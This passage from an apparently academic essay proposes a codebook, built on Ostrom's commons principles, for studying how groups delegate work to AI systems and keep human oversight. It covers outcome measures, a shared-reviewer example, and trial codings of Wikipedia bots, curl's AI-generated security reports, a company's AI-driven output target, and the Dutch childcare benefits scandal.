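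Ease of exit can change without anyone deciding to change it. *HAIF* warns that organisations under pressure to produce more keep delegating more, and it recommends that teams be able to take work back without stigma. A firm may have the right to switch off its AI system but have nobody left who remembers how to do the work. Coders should therefore ask who would do the work the day after the system was switched off, as well as what the contract allows.

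Even a simple variable requires several decisions. Nagel and Partelow (2022), in *A methodological guide for applying the social-ecological system (SES) framework*, reviewed 51 quantitative studies that had used a framework of Ostrom's. The methods varied so much that it was hard to combine the findings. They distinguish a variable, which is a general concept, from an indicator, which is how researchers measure it, and list four gaps that authors often leave unexplained. For the share of cases that people review, a codebook could fill the gaps like this:

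| Gap | Decision |
|---|---|
| Defining the variable | A review is a check by a person who can still change or stop the output |
| From variable to indicator | Outputs that a person opened before they took effect, as a share of all outputs |
| Measurement | Software logs for one month, or interviews with the people who check |
| Transforming the data | Keep the percentage, and sort it into bands only where other cases have no number |

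Beside this share, coders should record how many outputs each reviewer handles in an hour. An officer who reviews 300 claims an hour has twelve seconds for each, and it would be misleading to give her office the same code as one where officers take ten minutes. This rate bears on "span of control", an idea that *Intelligent AI Delegation* borrows from management research, where it means how many workers one manager can supervise. For AI, it means how many agents an expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors.

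### The eleven principles as coding questions

Others have reworded Ostrom's principles for AI, but for different subjects. Garrido-Merchán asks who belongs to the community that owns a dataset or a model. Ruan takes the boundary principle to be about which AI agents have standing in a society of agents. The questions below are about people who hand over tasks. The examples are invented, except those that name LLVM.

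| Principle | Coding question | Example of a "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Is it clear who may delegate these tasks to AI systems? | Only trained officers have an account |
| 1B | Is it clear which tasks or decisions the rules cover? | LLVM lists the kinds of contribution its policy covers |
| 2A | Do the rules fit the cost of an error? | Officers read every refusal and a sample of approvals |
| 2B | Do the people who gain from delegating bear the cost of checking? | LLVM contributors must check AI output before maintainers see it |
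| 3 | Can most of the people affected take part in changing the rules? | Claimants elect half of the committee that writes them |
| 4A | Does anyone audit what the AI systems do? | A panel re-examines fifty decisions a month |
| 4B | Do the auditors answer to the people affected? | Claimants can remove members of the panel |
| 5 | Do penalties for breaking the rules rise by steps? | A warning, then a month without access, then a permanent ban |
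| 6 | Can people appeal quickly and cheaply? | A free call leads to a person's decision within five days |
| 7 | Do suppliers and authorities respect the group's right to make its own rules? | The supplier can't remove an approval step without the group's consent |
| 8 | Do groups at several levels make rules that fit together? | The ministry sets minimum checks and each office adds its own |

Some of these questions differ a lot from the originals. In 4B, Ostrom's monitors answer to the users of the resource. In the benefits office, the users are the officers, and auditors who answered only to them might overlook mistakes that hurt claimants. The new question is therefore whether monitors answer to the people affected. Cox and colleagues found a strong link between accountable monitors and success, but because of this change, their finding is not evidence for the new version.

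Principle 7 was originally about governments. The new question also covers suppliers because a supplier can change the product overnight, while a ministry usually needs longer to change the law. Coders should answer separately for governments and suppliers, since a group may be free of state interference but entirely dependent on a company.

Principle 2A is the easiest to code circularly. If a clinic's AI system makes a serious mistake, a coder may conclude from the mistake that the rules did not fit the risk, and the principle will then seem to predict the outcome. Coders should judge the fit by how much harm an error could do, using only what people knew at the start of the snapshot.

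Three of the questions need an extra value:

- **1A: negotiated.** Everybody knows whom to ask, but there is no fixed list of who may delegate.
- **3: consulted only.** People can comment on the rules but have no vote or veto. At LLVM, members could comment on drafts of the AI policy, but an open discussion doesn't by itself show who had the power to decide.
- **5: not yet needed.** The group has a credible penalty that it has never had to use.

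### Two answers to each question, and two kinds of blank

Each of the eleven questions gets one answer for the rules in form and another for the rules in use. The manual in *Challenges and opportunities in coding the Commons* mixes the two. On the question of whether users can express their needs to the officials who decide, coders may answer yes only with some evidence that users take part. But when the same coders decide whether principle 3 is present, they have to ignore whether anyone uses the arrangements. A village with a petition procedure that nobody has tried could get a "no" on the question and a "yes" on the principle.

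LLVM's policy sets graduated penalties as its rules in form. When a contribution doesn't seem to comply, maintainers are supposed to ask for changes with a standard reply. If it clearly isn't making progress, they label it "extractive" so that other reviewers can spend their time on other work. If the contributor still doesn't improve it, they ask moderators to lock the conversation. The policy alone doesn't show the rules in use, but coders could count the labels and the locked conversations.

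The manual's glossary, following Ostrom, defines rules in use as what people teach a newcomer about how things are done. In an interview, a researcher could therefore ask the newest officer in the benefits office what colleagues told her to do with the AI system's refusals. If they told her to skim the long ones, that is the rule in use, even if the handbook has a different rule.

A blank can also mean two things, and neither of them is "absent". These are the four standard values:

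| Value | When to enter it |
|---|---|
| Yes | A source shows that the condition holds |
| No | A source shows that the condition does not hold |
| Not reported | No source covers it, but another document or an interview could |
| Not applicable | The question makes no sense for this case |

Arizona's manual had separate codes for missing information and for questions that did not apply. The team merged them before measuring agreement, partly because two coders who both found too little information might choose different codes. The test in the table should reduce that confusion by assigning "not reported" whenever a phone call could fill the blank. The manual's entry for user boundaries also confused missing information with "no", because it told coders to enter 0 if they could not easily tell from the text who had rights to the resource. A village could therefore be coded "no" just because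 its ethnographer wrote vaguely. In the new scheme, coders enter "no" if the rules themselves are vague and "not reported" if the source describes them too vaguely to tell.

### Two full entries

Here is one delegation variable in the Arizona manual's ten-part format:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Share of cases reviewed by people |
| Variable name | REVSHARE |
| Theory area | Delegation |
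| Short description | How much AI output a person checks before it takes effect |
| Detailed description | Count the outputs that a person opened, and could have changed or stopped, before they took effect. Divide by all outputs in the snapshot and enter a percentage. If the source gives no numbers, enter a band: none, under 10%, 10–49%, 50–99% or all. Enter one value for what the rules require and another for what people do. |
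| When to use it | The source is a written rule, a log, a count or an account by someone who does the checking |
| When not to use it | Another AI system does the checking, or people check only after the output has taken effect (code that under 4A) |
| Typical example | A doctor reads one AI-drafted letter in twenty before the clinic sends them: 5% |
| Unusual example | A programmer opens only the changes that fail an automatic test. Count the changes she opens. |
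| Near miss | An editor approves forty articles in two minutes without opening them. The rules may require 100%, but the value for what people do is 0%. |

And here is one of the principles:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Principle 4B: auditors answer to the people affected |
| Variable name | AUDITACC |
| Theory area | Design principles, monitoring |
| Short description | Whether the people who live with the results have power over the auditors |
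| Detailed description | Enter "yes" if affected people audit the AI systems themselves, or can choose or remove the auditors. Then record who selects the auditors: affected people, the group that delegates, its managers, the supplier, a public authority or someone else. Answer once for the written rules and once for what happens. |
| When to use it | A source describes who audits the AI systems and who appoints them |
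| When not to use it | Nobody audits the AI systems. Enter "no" for 4A and "not applicable" here. |
| Typical example | Tenants elect the panel that audits an AI system's ranking of housing repairs |
| Unusual example | Forum members take turns re-examining posts that an AI moderator has removed |
| Near miss | The supplier's staff audit the system and publish the results. Affected people can read the results but can't replace the auditors, so the value is "no". |

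The list of options for who selects the auditors follows the Arizona manual, which gives ten ways of choosing a guard, from having users take turns to using employees of an outside authority. If coders disagree about whether an auditor is really accountable, analysts can use the record of who selected the auditor, which is more reliable.

The scheme requires about 35 values for each snapshot, including the screen. Two coders who each code 60 snapshots would produce about 4,200 codes, a little over a third of what the Arizona team produced. If the budget is too small for that, researchers could drop the principles they have no reason to test, but they should keep both answers for the rest so that the database can identify cases such as a group that requires every check on paper and makes none of them.

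## Outcome measures in fisheries and forests, and for AI delegation

The codebook has questions about people, rules and AI systems, but it still needs a way to record outcomes. Commons researchers have often used a single measure of success. *Defining Success in the Commons* (Barnett, Partelow and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 45 studies that combined evidence from many cases, and 21 of them defined success in only one dimension. For 14 of the 21, that dimension was the state of the resource, such as the number of fish or the variety of species. Only three of the 45 considered equity, and only 19 mentioned whose success they were measuring.

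The last omission matters because people in the same case can want different things. Cox and colleagues and the Arizona team both coded a shellfish cooperative in north-west Connemara, Ireland, as a failure. It had set out to rebuild the native oyster stock and had not succeeded. But according to the original study, by Steins and Edwards, the cooperative also had a "hidden objective" of stopping fish farms from spreading into important fishing grounds, and it achieved that. The fishers could reasonably call this a success, but the codebooks had nowhere to record it.

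### Eight outcomes in one score

Gutiérrez, Hilborn and Defeo (2011), in *Leadership, social capital and incentives promote successful fisheries*, used a much broader measure. They studied 130 co-managed fisheries, in which fishers and the authorities share responsibility for management, using scientific papers, reports and interviews. They scored each fishery by counting how many of eight social, economic and ecological outcomes it had achieved, including community empowerment, sustainable catches, more abundant fish and better prices. Forty per cent of the fisheries scored 6 or more, 25% scored 4 or 5, 18% scored 2 or 3, and 17% scored 0 or 1.

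They then tested which features of a fishery went with a high score, and strong leadership came out as the most important. The University of Washington, where Gutiérrez worked, summarised the results as a list of things without which co-management typically fails:

- prominent community leaders and social cohesion
- clear incentives, such as a secure share of the catch or a secure fishing area
- protected areas, especially where local communities propose and monitor them and there are also limits on fishing

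Gutiérrez concluded that governments should spend more on finding community leaders and building social capital, instead of only imposing management from above.

Leadership isn't one of Ostrom's principles, so a codebook limited to them would have missed it. Schweik and English also found that open-source projects with hard-working leaders were more likely to succeed. The codebook for AI delegation should therefore include a question about leadership, such as whether one person has taken on the job of looking after how the group uses AI. Coders should answer it from evidence that predates the results.

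The scores can't show whether co-management works better than other systems, because every fishery in the sample was co-managed. They also don't show which outcomes improved. A score of 4 could describe a prosperous village that is running out of fish or a poor village with a recovering stock. Barnett and colleagues note that the analysis did not examine whether leadership and social cohesion affected the social, economic and ecological outcomes differently. Suppose strong leaders reliably help their communities achieve two more of the social outcomes but do nothing for the fish. Those communities would score two points higher on average, and a reader could easily conclude that good leaders protect fish stocks.

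One of the eight outcomes, whether the community is "empowered", is close to one of the causes. A community with a respected leader and strong social ties is already largely empowered, so a coder might give it that point even if the leader and the ties had achieved nothing else.

### Two outcomes considered together

Persha, Agrawal and Chhatre (2011), in *Social and Ecological Synergy*, used only two outcomes but looked at how they combined. They took 84 forests from the database of the International Forestry Resources and Institutions programme, 30 of them in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda and 54 in Bhutan, India and Nepal. Their measure of biodiversity was an estimate of the number of tree species. Their measure of livelihoods was the percentage of households that depended substantially on the forest for subsistence. They compared each forest with the others of its type and found that:

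- 27 per cent were above average on both measures
- 13 per cent were below average on both
- 60 per cent were above average on one and below on the other, which they called a trade-off

The 60 per cent is weaker evidence of conflict between livelihoods and biodiversity than it may seem. If the two measures were unrelated, and half the forests were above average on each, half would still be classed as trade-offs. Persha and colleagues conclude that there was no general relationship, positive or negative, between the two.

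Their main result is about who made the rules. They estimated the chance of each result with and without formal participation by local users in making the forest's rules, allowing for the size of the forest and how many households relied on it for cash income:

| Result | Users had no part in making rules | Users took part |
|---|---|---|
| Above average on both | 16% | 44% |
| Trade-off | 68% | 52% |
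| Below average on both | 17% | 5% |

(The columns sum to 101 per cent because of rounding.) The increase from 16 to 44 per cent is large but imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 48 percentage points. Participation seemed to matter most in small forests, especially those under 200 hectares. Persha and colleagues suggest that local people's knowledge of the forest improves the rules, and that people are more willing to accept rules they helped to write, but they say further work is needed to establish the mechanism.

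This is some of the best evidence for design principle 3, but it concerns participation that official policy granted, which is a rule in form. Some of these villages may have had a right to take part that nobody used, and others may have influenced the rules without having that right.

Outcome measures can also mislead when they count dependence as a benefit. A household may depend on a forest because the forest provides plenty or because the household has no other way to make a living. If a factory opened nearby and half the village took jobs there, the livelihood measure would fall even though people were better off. Measures of AI delegation would have the same problem if researchers treated heavy use as a benefit. Staff may use a system all day because it helps them, or because the firm has dismissed everyone who could have done the work without it.

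Averages are also a poor standard when every case is getting worse. If all 84 forests had lost half their species, some would still have been above average. Researchers coding AI delegation should use fixed thresholds, such as "people corrected at least nine in ten of the serious errors". Otherwise, they could count a fair number of successes in a sample where nobody has much control.

The trade-off group combines forests that are rich in species but support few households with forests that are poor in species but support many. Merging them simplified the analysis but hid which outcome people gave up. A study of AI delegation that did the same would group a slow office whose staff have full control with a fast one whose staff have none.

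### When the cause is part of the outcome

The Arizona team had 21 outcome variables. Twelve were about the resource and the infrastructure people built around it, four were about equity, and one was overall success. The other four recorded how much users trusted one another at the start and end of the period, whether trust changed, and whether users followed the rules. *Challenges and opportunities in coding the Commons* lists these four as outcomes, alongside the design principles that the team was testing. But monitoring and graduated sanctions are largely meant to get people to follow rules, and in Ostrom's theory good institutions are expected to build trust.

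This can make a useless institution look effective. Imagine 100 fishing villages, half of which penalise people who break the rules. The penalties make people more obedient but the rules are badly designed, so they don't help the fish:

| | Villages | Healthy fish | Healthy fish and obedient fishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | 50 | 25 | 20 |
| No penalties | 50 | 25 | 10 |

If success means healthy fish, the penalties make no difference. If success also requires obedience, they appear to double the success rate.

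It's hard to say how much this affected the Arizona results, partly because the team's three articles describe the same success variable differently. *Challenges and opportunities in coding the Commons* describes success as sustainable use without conflict. Baggio and colleagues add the absence of trust problems. *An iterative approach to case study analysis* uses sustainability, collective action and equity. A fishery with plenty of fish and no open conflict, but whose users distrust each other, would be a success in the first article and a failure in the second. The successful cases had about twice as many principles as the failures, and some of that gap may come from the overlap. The team could test this by repeating the analysis with only the twelve resource variables.

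Trust is still worth measuring, because people value it for its own sake and because a rule may protect a resource by building trust. Barnett and colleagues recommend measuring processes such as participation and inclusion, which they treat as intermediate steps toward social, economic and ecological outcomes. A codebook can include these steps without using them as substitutes for the outcomes.

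Under the definition proposed here, **a variable counts as an outcome only if coders could record it without knowing the group's rules and it isn't something the rules require people to do.** Coders put anything else that happens between the rule and the result in a separate category of steps. Analysts may study whether a rule leads to a step, or a step to an outcome, but they never add a step to an outcome score.

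In the invented benefits office, the three categories would look like this:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule | An officer must read every refusal before it goes out |
| Step | Officers read 60 per cent of refusals |
| Outcome | Of every 100 people who were entitled to the benefit, 4 never received it |

An expert could establish the outcome by re-examining old claims, without seeing the office's handbook. The office could also reach 100 per cent on the step and do no better on the outcome, if officers read every refusal too quickly to notice mistakes. A single score for "good oversight" would hide this valuable finding.

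### Five outcomes for AI delegation

The proposal has five outcomes. The last column lists the parts of the codebook that are so close to an outcome that analysts shouldn't use one to explain the other:

| Outcome | Indicators | Data source | Too close to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of the shared good | How long the last people in the queue wait; how many errors get through | Queue logs; experts re-examine a random sample | Share of cases reviewed |
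| Control that people still hold | Share of serious errors that people stop or correct in time; days to reverse a wrong decision; share of the work that staff can do unaided | The same sample; case records; a trial without the system | Principle 6; reversibility; ease of exit |
| Fairness | Error rate for the worst-treated group, compared with everyone else's | The same sample, with information on who was affected | Principle 2B, if coders count who does the checking |
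| Survival of a shock | Days until the work is back to normal | Service logs and interviews, or a drill | Ease of exit |
| Task performance | Speed, cost and quality of the delegated work | The group's records, with a sample rechecked | None |

Coders should record each indicator at the start and the end of a snapshot, as the Arizona team did for the quality of fish, water and timber. A three-week wait for a reviewer at the end of a snapshot is an improvement if the wait was six weeks at the start, but a decline if it was one week.

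**The condition of the shared good** is the equivalent of the condition of the fish or the trees. Averages can mislead, as they do on a canal whose last farmers get no water. If a software project reviews regular contributors' work within a day but makes newcomers wait two months, the average wait may look acceptable while the project loses people it will need later. Coders should record the wait for the slowest tenth of reviews as well as the average. For a good that people can spoil but not use up, such as an encyclopedia's accuracy, the error rate in a random sample of articles is more useful than any waiting time.

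**Control that people still hold.** The indicator is the share of the AI system's serious errors that people correct. The number of overrides alone can't be interpreted without knowing how often the system was wrong. Suppose two offices each decide 1,000 claims. In the first, the system makes 40 serious errors and officers correct 10 of them. In the second, it makes 10 and officers correct 8. The first office has more successful overrides, but its officers correct only 25 per cent of the errors, compared with 80 per cent in the second. To calculate this share, somebody outside the office has to establish how many errors there were.

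Coders should count an override as successful only if it is still in force a month later. An officer might restore a woman's benefit on Monday, only for the system to stop it again on Friday because the underlying record hasn't changed. Coders should measure the time to reverse a decision from when the affected person first complains to when they get what they were owed, rather than to when the office closes the case.

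The third indicator, the staff's ability to work without the system, needs a test because people tend to overestimate skills they have stopped using, and the codebook's variable for ease of exit is only an estimate. If the staff agree, researchers would give them twenty old cases to do by hand and compare their time and errors with records from before the delegation.

**Fairness.** A well-kept commons can be unfair. Barnett and colleagues mention a study of Mawlyngbna, a community in India whose forest governance was ecologically and institutionally robust, but which had internal inequality. The Arizona codebook has four useful questions about fairness: whether some users are disadvantaged, whether the worst-off come to harm, how far apart the most and least advantaged are, and whether that gap has changed. For AI delegation, coders could compare error rates across groups. If the benefits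 office wrongly refuses 2 per cent of all claims but 8 per cent of those from people who don't speak the national language, the record should include the second figure. Appeals are a bad source for this comparison because the people the system treats worst may also be the least able to appeal.

**Survival of a shock.** The most likely shocks are a supplier that withdraws a model or raises its price, a faulty update, and a sudden increase in work. Coders should record how long the group took to return to its normal amount and quality of work. Many groups will have had no shock during the snapshot, and coders should mark them "not tested" rather than "survived". Otherwise, the newest and luckiest arrangements would look the most robust. A drill can supply some of the missing results. For example, a firm could switch off its AI system for two days and see what happens to its customers' emails.

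Endurance alone is not a good measure of success. Barnett and colleagues describe a project by De Moor and others that used archives to trace the rules of Dutch, English and Spanish commons over up to 751 years. De Moor's team warned that longevity doesn't guarantee economic benefits or an even distribution of power. An AI arrangement may last because nobody remembers how to do the job any other way, so researchers should consider survival together with control.

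**Task performance.** Groups adopt AI systems because they want work done faster, more cheaply or better, so coders should record whether they got it. They should score it separately from the other four outcomes because a large gain here could easily hide losses there. Suppose the benefits office cuts its average decision time from twenty days to two, makes no more errors than before, and loses every officer who could assess a claim without the system. A combined score might show an improvement, and in the short run there may be one, but a reader who wants to know whether people are still in charge needs to see the loss separately. Suppliers and managers will also have more data on this outcome than on the others, and a stronger interest in a good result, so coders should recheck a sample of the work themselves.

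Recent studies measure some of this. Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy recorded how often its staff intervened and how often the hardest tasks succeeded. Intervening is a step people take and success is a measure of task performance, so neither shows how many serious errors people caught. *Who's in Charge?*, also from 2026, looked for signs that users regretted acting on a chatbot's advice, which is a rough measure of individuals' loss of control. The 2025 AI Agent Index records whether a product has a documented way to stop it, but not whether anyone has stopped one in time. Going by their published results, none of the three studies measured the condition of a shared good or how long a group took to recover from a shock.

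Researchers won't always have the budget to measure all five outcomes. A small budget is best spent on a random sample of the system's output, because the same sample can provide the error rates for the first three outcomes and part of the fifth. Two hundred outputs from each group would be enough to distinguish an error rate of 2 per cent from one of 10 per cent, though not from one of 3 per cent. Comparing groups of people within one office would require a larger sample, because only a few of the 200 outputs may concern the smallest group.

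### A hundred teams and one group of reviewers

All the outcomes discussed so far could look good in every case while the people involved lose something together. For example, a company might have a hundred software teams that share one group of specialist reviewers. Each team approves 30 AI-drafted changes a week and sends them to the reviewers, who look for security problems the team would probably miss. The reviewers can check 2,000 changes a week, and changes go live at the end of the week whether or not the reviewers have checked them.

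Each team has its AI system well under control. A person on the team approves or rejects every change and can undo one within minutes. The team could also write its own code if the system disappeared. A researcher who visited all hundred teams would record a good result for control at each one.

But 100 × 30 is 3,000, so 1,000 changes a week go live without a specialist checking them. Suppose that one change in 200 has a serious security flaw, and that the reviewers choose changes at random and catch every flaw in what they check. The company then lets through five flaws a week, or one every working day, and about 250 in fifty weeks. Any one team has ten unchecked changes a week and lets a flaw through only about once in twenty weeks, which looks to the team like occasional bad luck.

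No team can fix this by cutting back alone. If one team cuts its changes from 30 to 20, it gives up a third of its output, but the number of unchecked changes falls only from 1,000 to 990, and the chance that the reviewers check any given change rises only from 66.7 to 66.9 per cent. If all hundred teams cut to 20, the reviewers could check everything. Like Hardin's herders and the farmers at the head of a canal, each team would prefer that the others made the cut.

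The teams could agree on a limit of 20 changes each. Or each team could train someone to check ten changes a week for the common queue, which would provide the missing 1,000 checks. This would also satisfy principle 2B, since the people who send in the work would do more of the checking. Either rule would have to apply to all the teams, so a coder who looked only at each team's own rules wouldn't find it.

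One objection to this example is that not every change needs a specialist. If the reviewers can recognize the risky changes and check those first, the remaining 1,000 might be corrections to spelling and button colors, which would do little harm unchecked. This is a good reason to measure flaws in a random sample of live changes as well as the length of the queue, but not to go back to judging each team separately. Someone still has to look at all 3,000 changes together to find out whether the reviewers are choosing well.

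Asking each team what share of its changes the reviewers checked would help only a little. If reviewers worked in order of arrival, they might check every change from teams that submitted on Monday and none from teams that submitted on Friday. A researcher who happened to study three Monday teams would conclude that the reviewers were keeping up, while one who studied three Friday teams might blame those teams' rules, although the Monday teams could have the same rules.

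The proposed database can handle this because shared goods have their own table. Coders should record a dated set of outcomes for the shared good as well as for each arrangement. For the reviewers, these would be the number of changes that arrive each week, the number they can check, the number they do check, and the rate of flaws in a random sample of everything that goes live. Coders should also record the rules that cover all the teams at this level, such as a limit on submissions.

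Analysts then have to count at the level of the shared good too. If the reviewers are overloaded, that counts as one failure, even though a hundred arrangements are linked to it. To find out whether limits on submissions protect reviewers' time, researchers would need to compare many separate groups of reviewers, some with limits and some without. All hundred teams in this company would count as one case because they share one group of reviewers.

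## Four AI delegation cases coded as a trial

The codebook needs a trial on real cases before anyone pays people to code hundreds of them. The four cases below are English Wikipedia's approval of bots, the curl software project's handling of AI-written security reports, a company that told its developers to double their output, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. They were chosen because they are well documented or well known, so they can illustrate the codebook but cannot test any principle.

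The codes come from a small file of public documents on each case, and nobody has coded the cases a second time. The Dutch file contains the inquiries' published conclusions and some parliamentary papers, but not the full reports. "Not reported" therefore means only that there isn't enough information in the file to answer the question.

### Bots on English Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteers run programs called bots that edit articles automatically. The site's bot policy requires a bot to be harmless and useful, to have approval and to use its own account. A volunteer who wants to run one describes the task and the technical details in a public request, on which anyone can comment. According to the site's glossary of bot terms, the process checks that editors agree on the task and that the program is sound, and bots go through a trial before approval. A committee of volunteers, the Bot Approvals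 Group, supervises the bots, and administrators can block one that misbehaves.

These written rules are easy to code. Only approved operators may run bots (1A), each approval covers a described task (1B), and a trial limits the damage a faulty program can do (2A). Wikipedia's *Not ready to be a bot operator* says operators need no fixed qualifications but should know Wikipedia's norms. Local and global rules also fit together (8). According to *Steward requests/Bot status*, operators must follow the bot policy of the wiki where they want to work, and a global policy applies where a wiki has none.

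Practice is harder to code. In May 2011, an editor complained that a bot was converting the codes for Greek letters into the letters themselves regardless of context. Wikipedia's *Bot policy/Archive 25* (2011) records that a week later, the editor took the lack of response as a refusal by the Bot Approvals Group to decide. The editor moved the question to another page and planned to change the bot policy if a consensus formed there. This is good evidence that editors can help change the rules (3), but it casts some doubt on the group's supervision (4A).

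It is also unclear whether the Greek letters example counts as AI delegation, because a bot that swaps one character for another has no room to choose how it does the task. Wikipedia's policy covers both this kind of bot and bots that learn to recognise vandalism, which have some room to choose, so coders would have to separate them bot by bot.

Coders would also need to date rule changes carefully. An editor's list in Wikipedia's *Bot policy/Archive 22* describes a draft with a month-long trial for contested tasks and a new section on appeals. The current policy has an appeals section, but coders would need the policy's edit history to find out when each change took effect.

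### AI-written security reports at curl

curl is a free program for moving data across the internet, and billions of devices use it. Outsiders have AI systems search its code for security flaws and write reports, which the project's security team must check. The outsiders are the group that delegates, and the shared good is the team's time.

In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, explains that the project had paid rewards for confirmed flaws since April 2019. The programme led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost over $100,000. But the share of reports that proved to be real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15 per cent to less than 5 per cent in 2025, which he attributes partly to "AI slop". The project has changed its rules several times since:

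- **31 January 2026:** The rewards end, and reports move from HackerOne, a platform for security reports, to GitHub, which hosts curl's code. (Some of Stenberg's later posts give 1 February, the first day without rewards.)
- **1 March:** Reports return to HackerOne, still without rewards. *curl security moves again* (2026) lists GitHub's shortcomings, such as having no way to publish invalid reports.
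- **1 July:** The team stops accepting reports until 3 August, a break that Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). Customers with paid support contracts are exempt, according to LWN's *Stenberg: curl summer of bliss* (2026).
- **26 October:** Reports of low or medium severity go to a public list, and only serious ones stay private.

The first of these changes shows a gap in the codebook, which has no question about rewards. A snapshot is supposed to end when a change in the rules alters at least one variable. The rewards ended in January, but anyone could still send a report, the same team still checked it, and reporters still bore none of the burden. The best-known event in the case might therefore not start a new snapshot. The codebook needs a variable for what people gain by sending in more work, such as money, credit or progress towards a target.

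Even with that variable, coders could easily misread the sequence. In a weekly email of 12 February 2026, Stenberg wrote that reports had become less frequent but that some slop was still arriving. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), slop was no longer a problem, although almost every report involved AI. When a reader asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, who posts as bagder (2026), replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed", but a coder who saw only the sequence might credit the end of the rewards. Coders are also supposed to start a new snapshot when the model changes, but reporters choose their own models, and coders can't tell when each reporter switched.

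The question for principle 1A should be whether there is any limit on who may delegate. The current question is whether it is clear who may delegate, and at curl the answer is yes, because anyone may. But "absent" is the better code for curl, since a resource open to anyone has no boundary around its users.

The team immediately bans and publicly ridicules anyone who submits slop, so penalties do not rise by steps (5). Reporters don't share the burden of checking reports (2B). Stenberg considered charging a fee for each report but rejected the idea because handling payments takes work and a fee would also deter people with real findings.

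People on curl's public mailing list debated the future of the rewards in August 2025, but a small core team makes the project's decisions. According to Stenberg's *The 2026 curl team*, the team had six members in October 2026, all volunteers, and joining was by invitation only. "Consulted only" is therefore a suitable code for principle 3.

The October rules change some of the codes. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg invites anyone to comment on public reports and says the team can reassess a verdict if somebody objects convincingly (6). Keeping only serious flaws private also fits the harm an error could do (2A).

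The curl team had considered dismissing all low-severity flaws. But the CVE programme, an international system for cataloguing vulnerabilities, has an appeals process, and someone else would register any real flaw the team ignored. This is evidence of nesting (8) but also limits the team's freedom to make its own rules (7).

### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it adds the change to the product. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools, and by April 2026 about 90 per cent of pull requests had the company's "created-by-ai" label.

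The data cover 802 developers, but the main comparison uses the 564 who were active in at least three months. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. He et al. attribute only part of this increase to AI, and their main estimate of AI's effect is a 1.46-fold increase.

Reviewers could not keep up with the number of pull requests, which rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Because the total also grew, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

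The codebook has a variable for the share of output that people review, but the study doesn't give a single value for it. About 21 per cent of pull requests had received a written comment from a human reviewer by the end. About half received only an approval without a comment, and the data don't show whether the reviewer read or even opened the change. The true share could be anywhere from about 21 to 68 per cent, a range that spans two of the codebook's bands.

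The snapshots are also a problem. Three important models came out during the study, but the company's logs don't record which model each developer used. Developers also started using AI at different times. He and colleagues found that output changed little at the date of the target and more when each developer adopted AI. One date for the whole group would hide this difference, so coders should also record the share of the group using AI at the start and end of each snapshot.

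This case should probably pass the screen for a shared good. The invented travel firm's refund budget failed because a manager could block refunds, and a manager here could limit pull requests, but a limit would have worked against the company's own target. Coders should ask whether someone has the authority to impose a limit and what that person would lose by imposing it.

### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

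The Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications for risk, and officials examined those with high scores. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had unlawfully used applicants' nationality. The tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and made many of them repay large sums.

Two parliamentary inquiries followed, the first into the benefits scandal. The second reported in February 2024. According to the Dutch cabinet's reply, it covered how the state had fought fraud in social security and benefits from 1992 to 2021. Its committee concluded that in a hardened political climate all three branches of the state had been blind to people and the law. A paper of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, adds that this crushed people's lives.

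The separate answers for rules in form and rules in use work well here, because appeal (6) was present in form but absent in use. Parents could formally appeal to the courts, but the courts were one of the three branches that failed. In a speech on receiving the report, which the Tweede Kamer published, the speaker said that fighting the system had been hopeless from the start.

The speaker also said that checks and balances had not worked and that nobody had acted on warnings. Those remarks suggest a missing audit (4A), but they concern fraud policy as a whole. The inquiry covered three decades and many officials, laws and courts, while the delegation arrangement consists of one model and the people who used it. Coders could easily blame the model for all the harm, although some of it would have happened without one.

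Two other mistakes would be tempting:

- **Coding the parents' punishment under principle 5.** The principle concerns penalties for people who break the rules on using the model. What happened to the parents belongs with the outcomes.
- **Treating a question as a finding.** In *Lijst van vragen* (2024), members of parliament asked whether people had deliberately used nationality to single out applicants. The question alone is no evidence that they had.

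On this evidence, the Dutch case fails the screen for a shared good. The documents describe harm to individual families and violations of their rights, but no scarce resource that the model used up. The case would go into the comparison group, although it is probably the best-known failure of the four. Evidence that objections had overwhelmed the officials who handled them could change this classification.

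### The codes

curl has two columns because its rules changed so much. A question mark means that another careful coder could well enter something else. Most of the Wikipedia codes describe rules in form, and most of the others describe rules in use.

| Principle | Wikipedia, 2024 | curl, 2025 to January 2026 | curl, from 26 October 2026 | Company, June 2025 to April 2026 | Dutch benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
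| 1A. Boundary of people | Present | Absent? | Absent? | Present | Not reported |
| 1B. Boundary of decisions | Present | Present | Present | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2A. Fit | Present | Not reported | Present | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2B. Cost-sharing | Not reported | Absent | Absent | Absent? | Not reported |
| 3. Participation | Present | Consulted only | Consulted only | Not reported | Not reported |
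| 4A. Audit | Present | Present | Present | Present? | Absent? |
| 4B. Accountable auditors | Present? | Present? | Present? | Not reported | Not reported |
| 5. Stepped penalties | Not reported | Absent | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| 6. Appeal | Present | Not reported | Present | Not reported | Absent |
| 7. Autonomy | Present | Present | Present? | Not reported | Not reported |
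| 8. Nesting | Present | Present | Present | Not reported | Not reported |

Of the 55 codes, 22 are "not reported", and 17 of those are in the last two columns. The researchers who studied the company were interested in productivity and had little reason to describe how it settled disputes or who could change its rules. Interviews with a few of its engineers could probably fill most of the company's column. For the Dutch case, the next step would be to read the full inquiry reports.

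### Three codes that careful coders could dispute

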